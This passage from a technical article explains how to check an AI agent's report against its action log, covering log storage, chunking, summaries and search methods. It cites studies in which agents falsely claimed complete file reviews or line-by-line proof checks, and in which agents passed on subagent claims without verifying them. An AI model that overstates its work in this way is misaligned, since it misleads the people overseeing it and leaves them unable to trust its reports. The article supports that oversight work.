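WHERE path LIKE 'migrations/%'
ORDER BY step;
```

In the invented run, the query correctly returns no rows. But if the program fills `changes` only from calls to the edit tool, the query would miss any files that the formatter changed at step 2,210. The command for Ruff, the formatter in the example, gives only a dot as the path, meaning the current folder, and Ruff normally prints only how many files it changed. If one of them had been a migration, neither this query nor a text search for "migrations" would have found it. Scripts, code generators and version-control commands that switch branches can also change files without naming them. How much an empty result proves therefore depends on how the table was filled. The same problem comes up again with false "unsupported"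 verdicts.

A partial remedy is to list the shell commands that could have written something and have the judge read them. At the share reported in *AgentLogs*, about 1,500 of 4,000 calls would be shell commands. At 20 tokens per command, the list would be 30,000 tokens, or 2.5% of the log. The judge would notice the formatter, but it could not tell what `python cleanup.py` had done without seeing the script.

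A better remedy is to record changes where they happen. The recorder can hash every file before and after each shell command and add a row to `changes` for each difference. It can instead run a file watcher, which reports changes as they occur. TanStack, a collection of open-source developer tools, includes a watcher for the isolated environments where agents work. It reports that a file has changed but omits the diff by default to avoid the extra computation. That report would be enough to start checking the migrations claim. Even with a watcher, it may be hard to tell which call made a change when several processes are running at once.

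### Inspect Scout, Docent and OpenTelemetry

Existing tools do only part of this work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* introduces an open-source program that analyses logs from Inspect, Claude Code and several monitoring services. Scout stores each log, known as a transcript, as a row in a database. The columns include the task, the model, the score, the number of messages and any error that ended the run. Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* shows how to filter on these columns, for example to select every run of one benchmark by OpenAI's models.

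The messages and events are in two further columns, each holding one long string of JSON, a text format for structured data. A filter on the ordinary columns can find the right run among thousands, but not the right tool call within it. To find the call, Scout uses scanners, functions that go through a transcript and return what they find. A scanner can match text patterns, ask a language model a question or run custom code on individual events. Scout numbers the messages for the model and extracts the numbers the model cites, so readers can trace a finding to specific messages. UK AISI's *Scanners* explains that scanners can run during or after an evaluation, and that the results normally go into a separate folder, leaving the log unchanged.

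*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) used Scout on 1,247 transcripts of agents attempting computer-security challenges. The researchers suspected that some agents had refused to carry out steps, so they had a scanner look for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. Structured fields don't help much in finding refusals, because an agent can refuse without making a tool call or causing an error.

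Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, has a fuller query language. Transluce's *DQL Schema* lists separate tables for runs, transcripts, groups of transcripts and judges' results. A run with several agents can have one transcript for each, and groups can contain other groups, which preserves the links between parent agents and subagents. Each transcript's messages, however, are again a single block of JSON. Transluce's *Execute DQL Queries* shows how to decode the block and count its messages, but it lists no function for turning a JSON array into rows, so a developer would have to extract individual tool calls before querying them.

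Docent can still narrow what the judge reads. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query selects the material and a language model then reads each row of the result. The query can request a slice of a transcript by message number. In one example, the query uses the position of the first error, which the developer has stored with the transcript, and the model reads that message and the three on each side. The messages keep their original numbers, so citations point to the right place in the full log.

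Two of Docent's defaults could mislead a checker. Docent returns at most 10,000 rows per query and sets a flag when it cuts a result short. A program that ignores the flag could wrongly conclude that an event in the omitted rows never happened. Docent also hides metadata from the judge unless the developer asks for it. If the developer stored exit statuses as metadata, the judge would by default read the test output without them.

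OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, which companies use mainly to monitor their services. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common fields for AI applications. When an agent runs a tool, the record includes the type of operation and, if available, the tool's name, the call's identifier and the type of any error. The arguments and the result are optional, and the conventions advise against recording messages and outputs by default because they are large and often sensitive. A developer who follows that advice gets a log that can help find a slow tool but is nearly useless for checking an agent's report, because it might show that the agent ran a shell command at 19:52 without showing the command or what it printed.

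Developers can turn on full recording, or they can store the content elsewhere and record a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for large systems in everyday use. Either way, the conventions have no dedicated fields for file paths, exit statuses or diffs, so an indexing program would have to extract those from the arguments and results. The fields may still change. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, says they are still in development.

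### What recording loses

Searching a log can't recover what the recorder left out. Long outputs are often cut, either by the agent program or by the recorder. If the agent program cuts an output before the model sees it, the log correctly shows what the agent saw, and a claim about the missing part has no basis in that output. If the recorder cuts it afterwards, the agent may have seen evidence that the checker can't. Inspect's sandbox events, which record commands and file operations in the agent's isolated environment, keep at most 100 lines of output. The final test run prints a line for each of 212 tests, so more than half of the results would be missing from that event, although the matching tool event might still contain them.

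Whole files can fail in the same way. According to UK AISI's changelog, Inspect used to read some truncated log files as empty but now raises an error. A checker given one of these seemingly empty logs would have found no support for any claim in the report.

Compaction shortens the agent's context but doesn't have to affect the log. The log loses events only if the developer saves the agent's final context, where a summary has replaced the early steps, instead of the full history. LatticeFlow, which makes tools for evaluating AI systems, has a log format that marks each compaction with an event, with fields for the method and the number of tokens before and after. A checker can then at least tell where something is missing.

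Subagents' logs are easy to overlook because agent programs store them in different places. In one of Smyth and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5 used seven subagents to read 519 files and correctly reported full coverage. A checker with only the main agent's log would have had little more than the subagents' reports to confirm this. Those reports are not reliable evidence. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

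Some effects never appear in the agent's log. A server that the agent left running may write to a database an hour later, or an email may bounce after the mail program has reported success. A file watcher would not detect either, so the checker would have to consult the database or the mail server.

### Testing a claim of complete review

With good records, a checker can run Smyth and colleagues' test of whether an agent read every file in a folder as a single query. If `required_files` lists the files in the folder and `reads` lists those whose contents reached the agent, the query returns every file that contradicts the claim:

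```sql
SELECT path FROM required_files
EXCEPT
SELECT path FROM reads;
```

The researchers converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation and extra spaces before searching the tool outputs for each file's unique lines, so that formatting differences would not hide a match. They also collected the subagents' records and counted a file if any agent had seen one of its lines.

The benchmark OverclaimBench has five reviews. The researchers planted defects in each set of files, which let them measure what an incomplete review missed.

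| Review | Files | Input tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Security of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's work | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

Each review fits in the context windows of all eight proprietary models in the study, so those agents could have read everything. They ran in their makers' command-line programs, while four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The agents were prompted to report the scope of their review and were not pressured to lie. Each model did each review 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

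In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Claude Fable 5 did best, with complete coverage in 47 of 100 runs, while Gemini had complete coverage in none of its 40. The researchers then gave a language model the agent's report and the lists of files the agent had and had not touched. This judge sorted the incomplete reviews into those that admitted the gap, those that did not mention it and those that explicitly claimed to have read everything.

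| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omitted the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, and the rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The query would list those 85 files, but a judge has to decide whether that sentence counts as a claim to have read them.

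Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The five reviews differ in difficulty, so unread files may not explain the whole difference. In a more direct comparison, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every relevant line had appeared in a tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

In a second experiment, with 1,200 runs of six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. It also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the number of those that were misleading from 276 to 183, although the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

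These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. They ran the judge eight times for each of its 774 verdicts, and all eight runs agreed in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was correct. The count of unread files does not depend on the judge, but it does require a complete record of tool outputs.

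The test for a touched file is also very lenient, since one line is enough. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. If the checker required every line, only 19.3% of all runs would pass, and passing would still show only that the text had reached the agent. When researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to review, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

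## Splitting and summarising the log

A checker has to split a log that is longer than the judge's context window into chunks, which are pieces that it stores, searches or reads as a unit. It also needs chunks to search a log, because a search has to return something shorter than the whole log. Where one chunk ends and the next begins determines which events the judge sees together.

### Where to cut

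The simplest program cuts the log after a fixed number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens per chunk, the invented log of 1.2 million tokens becomes 120 chunks. Suppose the last cut, at token 1,190,000, falls right after the agent's command to run the full test suite at step 3,980. Chunk 119 then ends with the command, and its result, 212 passing tests, is at the start of chunk 120. The judge needs both the command and its result, so neither chunk alone supports the claim that all tests pass, although the whole log does.

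Long outputs are the most likely to be split. If a call and its output together take up $q$ tokens, a cut every $c$ tokens splits them with probability $q/c$, when $q < c$. For an average step of 300 tokens, the probability is 3%. The final test run prints 212 lines of 20 tokens each, or about 4,300 tokens including the command, so its probability is 43%.

A common remedy is to let neighbouring chunks overlap. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, splits its training logs this way. It also repeats the opening part of the log, in which the agent reads a research paper, at the start of every piece. A checker could do the same with the user's request. But an overlap of $o$ tokens guarantees that some chunk contains a passage whole only if the passage is no longer than $o$, and for a log of $L$ tokens the amount to read rises to about

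$$T \approx L\,\frac{c}{c-o}.$$

The chunks would have to overlap by 4,300 tokens to guarantee that one of them contains the whole final test run, and the judge would then read 1.75 times the length of the log.

Cutting the log only between steps takes less work and keeps each call with its output. Each step can be its own chunk for searching, while for reading the program can pack consecutive steps together until a chunk is full. Very small chunks lose context, so the program should attach the working directory and step number to each one.

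Chunks can also follow the agent's subtasks. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), another paper on training agents, includes a prompt for a language model to group consecutive actions by sub-goal and describe each group. In its example from a simulated household, one group of three actions ends with the agent taking a roll of toilet paper, and a second group of two puts the roll on its holder. Subtasks are sensible units and the descriptions can serve as labels, but a model has to read the whole log to find them.

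No cutting rule brings the two latency measurements together, because they are 3,757 steps apart.

### Outputs longer than a chunk

Sometimes one output is longer than a chunk, as when a failing test suite prints thousands of lines of error traces. The safest approach is to split the output at line breaks and start each part with the command, the step number and a note such as "part 2 of 5". This keeps every line and shows the judge that there are other parts. Keeping only the beginning and end leaves less text to process, and it often preserves the result because test programs usually print their totals last. However, it removes any failing test or changed file that appears only in the middle.

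A program can also choose what to keep. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which shortens a whole run to fit within 50,000 characters and then calls a judge once. It rewrites structured data in a more compact notation and replaces text repeated from an earlier step with a short reference. It labels each output as normal, a warning or an error, using rules that a language model wrote beforehand. If the run is still too long, it shortens the longest normal outputs first, then the warnings, and the errors last.

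Within an output, the program picks passages one at a time. If $a$ is a text made from the task and the step's input, and $S$ is the set of passages it has already picked, the next passage is the $u$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(u,a) - (1-\lambda)\max_{v \in S}\text{sim}(u,v).$$

Here sim measures how similar two texts are. The first term favours relevant passages and the second penalises repetition, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

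Phan and colleagues tested this on 73 failed runs in which people had marked where things went wrong. LiteTrajEval located 83.1% of the marked failures to within three steps in one group of runs and 82.1% in the other. AgentRx, which calls the same model several times per run, located 45.4% and 59.2%. These percentages leave out the runs in which a method reported no failure, which were at most 14% of the total. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total and AgentRx $2.46. But the runs were short, averaging about 36,000 characters in the second group, so many fitted without shortening.

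LiteTrajEval has the wrong priorities for checking a report. It shortens normal outputs first, but the evidence for a true claim is usually a normal output, such as 212 passing tests. The final test output also resembles 46 earlier ones, so much of it could be replaced with references to other steps. A checker could avoid both problems by building $a$ from the claim and protecting the outputs that match it. The budget would also have to grow, because 50,000 characters across 4,000 steps is only 12.5 per step, too few for many commands.

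### STITCH: reading the pieces in order

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) presents STITCH, the most fully described method for reading a log piece by piece. STITCH scores parts of a run to select training data for coding agents. It doesn't check claims, but it has to deal with the same kind of long logs.

STITCH treats the log as a numbered sequence of messages $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and marks each as a safe or unsafe place to stop. It is safe to stop after a tool's output or when the user gives a new instruction. It is unsafe while a call is still waiting for its output. Let $\sigma(s_t)$ be 1 if message $t$ is safe and 0 if not. If the previous piece ended at message $t_{k-1}$, the next one ends at

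$$t_k = \min\Bigl(\{\,t : t - t_{k-1} \ge \ell_{\min},\ \sigma(s_t)=1\,\} \cup \{\,t_{k-1}+\ell_{\max}\,\}\Bigr).$$

The piece ends at the first safe point after a minimum length, or at the maximum length if there is no safe point between the two.

In the invented run, the command for the final test run is event 8,041 and its output is event 8,042. Suppose each piece must have 300 to 400 events and the previous piece ended at event 7,741. The program can first end the next piece at event 8,041, but that is unsafe because the tests have not finished. It ends the piece at event 8,042 instead, which keeps the command and its output together.

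The maximum can still force a bad cut. If the log records a subagent's work in the same sequence as the main agent's, the call that started the subagent may stay open for hundreds of events. The formula also measures length in messages, not tokens, so a checker would need a separate rule for very long outputs.

A language model then reads the pieces in order. With each piece $B_k$, it also receives $m_{k-1}$, a short memory of what had happened by the end of the previous piece, and it returns two things:

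$$(S_k, m_k) = f_{\text{map}}(B_k, m_{k-1}).$$

$S_k$ is a list of the subtasks in the piece. Each entry has a summary, the subtask's start and end positions, and a score from 1 to 10 for how well the agent reasoned and acted. $m_k$ is the updated memory, which the model receives with the next piece. For example, if the next piece starts in the middle of a repair, the model can understand it because the memory can include what was broken. The memory is empty before the first piece.

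After the last piece, STITCH puts all the lists together and makes one final judgment from them:

$$E = f_{\text{reduce}}\Bigl(\bigcup_{k} S_k\Bigr).$$

This step assesses whether the agent had a coherent strategy, finished the task and avoided repeating actions without making progress. Its input is the list of summaries and scores, so a detail that no summary mentions cannot affect the result.

A Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters solved 26.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, before this training. It solved 34.4% after training on conventionally filtered runs and 43.4% after training on runs that STITCH selected. The gain comes from the whole pipeline, which also uses a statistical model to discard weak runs before any language model reads them, so the results do not measure how much the safe cuts or the memory contribute.

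In a checker based on STITCH, each reading should return the events that support or contradict each claim, with their event numbers, instead of scores. The model could also lose evidence when it rewrites the memory. If the program cuts the invented log into 24 pieces of about 50,000 tokens, the latency of 840 ms is in the first piece and the 310 ms is in the last, so the model has to keep the first figure through 23 rewrites. If it kept the figure 98% of the time at each rewrite, the figure would reach the last piece only 63% of the time. It is safer for the program to add findings to a list that it never rewrites, and to use the memory only for context.

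### Reading every piece or only a few

Reading in pieces fits any context window, but it saves nothing compared with reading the whole log at once. If there are $K$ pieces and each prompt carries $h$ extra tokens of instructions, claims and memory, the total is

$$T_{\text{pieces}} = L + Kh.$$

If each prompt carries 1,500 extra tokens, splitting the invented log into 24 pieces adds 3% to the tokens the judge has to read, and splitting it into 120 adds 15%. Retrieving a few passages for each claim still uses far fewer tokens. A running memory also slows the check, because the judge has to finish each piece before starting the next. Without one, the checker can send all the pieces at once.

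In return, the judge sees every event, which it must do to rule out a change to the migrations folder, and it reads much less text at a time. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates the errors of this approach into three kinds: missed links between pieces, confusion that grows with prompt length, and mistakes in combining the results. Splitting reduces the total confusion if confusion more than doubles when the length doubles. For example, if the expected number of errors grew with the square of the length, ten pieces would together produce a tenth as many errors as one long prompt. In the paper's experiments, a weaker model that read in pieces could clearly beat a stronger one that read everything at once, if the task depended little on links between pieces. The claim about the tests meets that condition because one passage holds the evidence, but the latency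 claim does not.

How to combine the results depends on the claim. A majority vote would fail for the claim about the tests, because the evidence is in only one of the 24 pieces and the judge would correctly find nothing in most of the others. Accepting any support would also fail if an earlier run of the suite had passed before the agent changed the code again. A single contradiction is enough to refute the claim about the migrations folder, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces. If the judge wrongly reports a change in 2% of the pieces, 38% of logs with 24 pieces and 91% of logs with 120 will have at least one false report. The checker should therefore reread the events behind a reported change before it returns a verdict.

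Some systems drop the oldest steps until the rest of the log fits, instead of reading every piece or searching for the relevant ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to look for the step at which a run went wrong. To score a step, a model reads the task description, the earlier steps and the step itself, within a limit of 8,192 tokens. If they don't fit, the program removes the oldest steps one at a time, but never the task description or the step being scored.

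This may be a reasonable compromise for finding a recent mistake. But it makes a report's claims about the starting point, and its claims that something never happened, harder to check. Claims about the end of the run are easier to check, but the judge can still miss evidence for them. In the invented log, the 20 steps after the final test run take up about 5,800 tokens, so a judge with room for 8,192 could not also fit the 4,300 tokens of the test run.

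### Summaries as a map

A summary of each subtask gives the judge an overview of the whole log. If the invented run has 80 subtasks of 50 steps each, 100-token summaries come to 8,000 tokens in total, less than 1% of the log. The judge can use the summaries to pick the subtasks that might bear on a claim, and then read the original events. STITCH's lists suit this because each entry gives the start and end of its subtask. SAURON also treats its summary as advisory rather than as evidence.

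Making the map requires reading the whole log once, so it is worth making only if the checker will use it many times, for example for separate prompts about each claim or for a later audit. The map can also mislead a judge. If it summarises steps 2,200 to 2,250 as tidying the code, a judge looking for changes to the migrations folder may never open that subtask and so miss the formatter run.

### How verdicts change when the judge can't see the detail

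Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how a judge's verdicts change when it sees only part of a run. They used 2,203 examples from four benchmarks, with questions such as whether a step was correct, whether a run was safe or which of two runs was better. Seven models each judged every example twice, first from the full run and then with some of the events replaced by a marker. The underlying run, the question and the correct answer stayed the same.

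The experiment used three kinds of marker. One replaced several tool calls and their outputs, as if the agent had carried out a single larger operation. Another replaced work that a subagent might have done. The third replaced the early history and left recent events in place, as compaction does. None of the markers described what it replaced, so the experiment tests a greater loss of information than a written summary would cause.

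Of the judgments that were correct on the full run, 31.0% became wrong or disappeared with the first kind of marker, 30.9% with the second and 20.3% with the third. The kind of failure depended on how the judge worked. The table gives the results for the first kind of marker.

| How the judge worked | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First decided whether the visible evidence was sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
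| Could request the events behind one marker | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Reviewed its own judgment of the evidence a second time | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Judging directly gives the lowest total, but it isn't necessarily the most reliable method. On the two benchmarks where a verdict amounts to approval or rejection, direct judges approved 41.3% of the runs they had correctly rejected when they could see everything, once the detail was hidden. Judges that considered whether the evidence was sufficient approved 29.4%. Both figures cover all three kinds of marker. Declining to answer is often right when evidence is missing, but a checker that treated every such response as "unsupported" would reject many true claims.

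When Sheshanarayana and Goli put the missing events back, 85.5% of the failed judgments became correct again, while 5.2% of the judgments that had stayed correct with the markers became wrong. They also compared different amounts of detail in a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks. Asking again with the same marker in place corrected between 22.5% and 33.1% of the failures, so some failures came from an unstable judge rather than the missing evidence. Adding the names of the actions and tools in order, without arguments or outputs, raised this to between 34.0% and 53.9%. Restoring the exact events corrected far more, between 73.6% and 82.5%.

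The judge that could request events comes closest to using a map. At the first stage, it either gives a verdict or names one marker and explains why it needs the events behind that marker. At the second stage, it receives those events along with everything it saw before, and must give a verdict without making another request. Judges requested events in 37.4% of cases.

Averaged over all the models, this produced more failures than direct judging, but the results varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, did better with requests than with direct judging on all four benchmarks. With the first kind of marker, its failure rate was between 3.4% and 10.7% when it could make requests, between 6.4% and 18.3% when it judged directly, and between 33.2% and 95.2% when it had to assess the evidence without being able to ask for more. By contrast, the open model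 GPT-OSS-120B failed in 55.7% of cases on one benchmark when it could make requests, compared with 15.1% when it judged directly. A developer who wants a judge to work from a map should therefore test whether the chosen model requests the original events when it needs them.

### Summaries compared with a searchable log

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) compares summaries with a complete log. Its system, GrepMem, is a memory for a working agent rather than a checker, but its design involves the same choice about what to keep. The agent's context is compacted as usual, and the program also saves every message and tool output to a plain text file. The agent can search the file for patterns, as with `grep`, and see either the matching lines or only the number of matches.

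The researchers trained the same model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, to use GrepMem and four other methods, each with a context window of 32,768 tokens. They tested all five on ContextBench, a benchmark from *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the agent receives a stream of keys and values and has to give the exact value for a key. In the other, log triage, it receives service logs and has to find particular entries or count them. A typical question is how many error lines came from the service "billing". The streams ran from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens, and the agent saw the questions only afterwards.

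They also used logs of agent runs from AMA-Bench, feeding them to the model in parts and again putting the questions at the end. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Method | Exact values | Log triage | Questions about agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything until the window is full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| Summarise and continue | 13.9 | 6.6 | 45.2 |
| Hide old tool outputs | 20.7 | 6.6 | 44.9 |
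| Keep notes, an archive and a searchable message history | 99.9 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
| GrepMem | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.1 |

On ContextBench, the two methods that discard detail scored between 6.6% and 20.7%, while GrepMem scored above 95% on both tasks. Part of the training data resembled ContextBench, but GrepMem scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on log triage even before training. GrepMem used 19% more tokens than summarising alone, but less than a third as many as the method with notes and an archive.

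GrepMem beat summaries by only 0.9 percentage points on the questions about agent runs, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens. Yang, Shi and Zhao attribute the small lead to the type of question. A summary can't contain thousands of arbitrary values, and nobody knows in advance which one will matter. It also can't answer a counting question unless the model happened to count the right thing while writing it. But many of the AMA-Bench questions are about why something happened or how a state changed, and a summary would normally include a sentence such as "the agent went back because the door was locked".

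The near-tie is weak evidence that summaries preserve what matters in an agent's log. In another version of the test, the model could search the original runs directly with every memory method, yet the four methods other than the first in the table still scored only between 44.5% and 46.4%. The small model's ability to reason about the runs, rather than its access to them, may have limited those scores.

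Zhao and colleagues isolated the loss more directly in AMA-Bench. In a simulated world of rooms and objects, they gave a model exactly the original turns it needed to answer each question, and it answered 46% correctly. They then replaced those turns with the versions that four memory systems had stored, and accuracy fell to between 27% and 37%. The model still had the entries for the right turns, but rewriting them had removed details that the answers depended on.

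Most of the claims in the invented report resemble the ContextBench tasks. The number of tests and the two latencies are exact values, and checking that nothing changed in the migrations folder is like counting matching entries and getting zero. The claim about `test_cache_race` is about a change of state, which a summary might well describe, but the judge still needs the test's name and the positions of two events.

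A checker has an advantage over the agent in these experiments because it has the report before it starts reading the log. It can tell the summarising model to copy every latency measurement and every `test_cache_race` result word for word, with event numbers. This makes the summaries more useful for checking those 12 claims, but not for answering questions that come up later, so the checker should also keep the original log.

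## Searching by keyword and by embedding

A checker that keeps the original log can search it and give the judge only the passages that are relevant to a claim. A keyword search looks for particular words in the log, while an embedding search looks for passages with a similar meaning. Both can miss evidence, but they often miss different evidence.

### Pattern search

The simplest keyword search is `grep`, a standard command that reads a text file line by line and prints every line that contains a given pattern. To check the claim about `test_cache_race`, the checker can run:

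```
grep -n "test_cache_race" log.txt
```

The `-n` option adds line numbers, which a program can convert into event numbers. The pattern can also be a regular expression, which can match many different strings. For example, `[0-9]+ passed` matches "212 passed", "198 passed" and every other total.

Keyword search needs no model and no preparation. If the exact string is anywhere in the log, `grep` will find it, which helps explain GrepMem's high scores on exact values.

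The hard part is choosing the search string. Suppose the agent's report had mentioned "the flaky cache test" without giving its name. The tool outputs list the test as `test_cache_race`, so searching them for the report's phrase finds nothing, and a true claim looks unsupported. Searching for "cache" would find the right output along with a large part of the log, because the whole task is about a cache. Numbers can also be written in different ways. If the benchmark had printed 0.84 s, a search for "840" would have missed it.

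Another drawback is that `grep` prints its matches in file order and doesn't rank them by relevance. If a pattern matches 600 lines, a person or another program still has to choose among them.

### Ranking matches with BM25

BM25 is a formula that search engines have long used to put the best matches first. It scores each chunk by the query words it contains, and rare words count for more than common ones. For a query $q$ and a chunk $d$,

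$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\right)},$$

$$\text{idf}(t) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right).$$

$f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the chunk, $|d|$ is the chunk's length, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average chunk length. $N$ is the number of chunks, and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

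Suppose the checker indexes the agent's 4,000 tool calls, without their outputs, as one chunk each. The word "pytest" occurs in 600 of these events because the agent was always running some part of the test suite. The name "test_cache_race" occurs in only 6, because the agent seldom ran that test by itself. Their rarity weights are

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{3400.5}{600.5}\right) \approx 1.9 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\left(1 + \frac{3994.5}{6.5}\right) \approx 6.4.$$

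If a call is of average length and contains a word once, the fraction in the first formula equals 1, and the word adds its rarity weight to the score. A call that contains both words therefore scores 8.3, and one that contains only "pytest" scores 1.9, so the calls that name the test rank first. If the agent ran the test by name at step 22, that call is among them, and the checker can look up its output to see the failure.

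Repeating a common word adds little to a call's score. A call of average length that contained "pytest" ten times would score 3.7, and more repetitions could not raise the score above 4.2.

The formula also reduces the scores of long chunks, which can hurt a search of test outputs. If each step is indexed as one chunk, the final test run is about 14 times as long as the average chunk, so a word that occurs once in it adds only 15% of its rarity weight. This penalty makes sense for articles, since a long article mentions many things in passing, but the most important line of a long test output may be the last one. Splitting the output into parts or lowering $b$ reduces the penalty.

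Results also depend on how the program divides text into words. If it splits names at underscores, `test_cache_race` becomes "test", "cache" and "race", and a search for "the flaky cache test" can find it, although hundreds of other steps will match too. If it keeps the name whole, a search for the exact name finds it easily because the name is rare, but the description doesn't match it. An index can store both forms.

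### Embedding search

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. A model first computes an embedding for every chunk of the log, and the program stores them. When a claim arrives, the same model computes an embedding for the claim. The program then compares it with each stored embedding and returns the closest chunks. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

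$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the claim's embedding were (1, 2), a chunk at (2, 4) would score 1, a chunk at (2, 1) would score 0.8, and a chunk at (2, −1) would score 0. Real embeddings are much longer. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models with embeddings of 384 to 4,096 numbers.

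An embedding search has a fair chance of matching a claim about "the flaky cache test" to outputs that mention `test_cache_race`, even though the word "flaky" isn't in them. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes fails for no obvious reason, and race conditions are a common cause. An embedding model that has learned this association may place the claim close to those outputs.

The claim that all 212 tests pass is harder to check by embedding. The log contains 47 outputs from the same suite, with nearly identical text and therefore nearly identical embeddings. The few characters that distinguish "212 passed" from "209 passed, 3 failed" may hardly change the embedding, and the similarity score doesn't reflect which run came last. If the search ranks the 47 outputs in effectively random order, its top five will include the final run only 11% of the time. The judge might then see five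 earlier runs with failures and conclude that the log contradicts a true claim. Filtering the log by the test command and sorting the results by step number is much more reliable for this claim.

Text length also matters when searching by embedding. Zhao, Hu and colleagues limited the models' input to 1,024 tokens of each text by default. With the same limit, a model would embed the 4,300-token final test run without its last line, which contains the total.

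### Combining searches and reranking the results

Keyword and embedding searches often return different relevant documents, according to earlier research cited by Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, so a checker can gain by using both. The scores are not comparable, since BM25 might give 8.3 and cosine similarity 0.8 for the same passage. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in each list:

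$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_r(d)}.$$

The sum runs over the lists in which the passage appears, and $k$ is usually 60. A passage ranked fourth in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/64 + 1/65 = 0.0310. A passage ranked first in one list and twentieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289, so it ranks lower in the combined list.

Fusion favours passages that both searches find, so it can rank evidence too low when only one search finds it. The output for "the flaky cache test" might be first in the embedding list and missing from the keyword list. Its score would be 1/61 = 0.0164, slightly less than that of a passage at rank 61 in both lists. A checker can avoid losing such evidence by keeping the first few results from each list, whatever their combined scores.

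The next step is often reranking. An embedding model encodes each passage without the claim, but a reranker processes the two together and scores how relevant the passage is to the claim. It must run once per pair, so the program applies it only to the best results of the first search. With 12 claims, 100 candidates per claim and 300 tokens per candidate, a reranker would process 360,000 tokens, equal to 30% of the invented log's length. Rerankers are usually small models, so this still costs much less than having the judge read the same text.

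Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested 13 rerankers on the top 100 results from one embedding model. They scored the final rankings with nDCG@10, which considers only the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant ones near the top. If a query has only one relevant passage, the score is 100 when that passage comes first, 50 when it comes third and 0 when it isn't in the top ten. The embedding model alone averaged 54.8. Every reranker raised this average, the weakest to 59.1 and the best to 68.7. One with only 270 million active parameters reached 63.2.

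A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search left out of its 100 candidates. It also scores passages only by relevance, and all 47 test runs are relevant to the claim that the tests pass.

### Results on chat histories

Two of the main comparisons of keyword and embedding search use conversations between people or between a user and an assistant. These conversations differ from agent logs in ways that affect both methods, for example by containing more paraphrase and fewer identical outputs.

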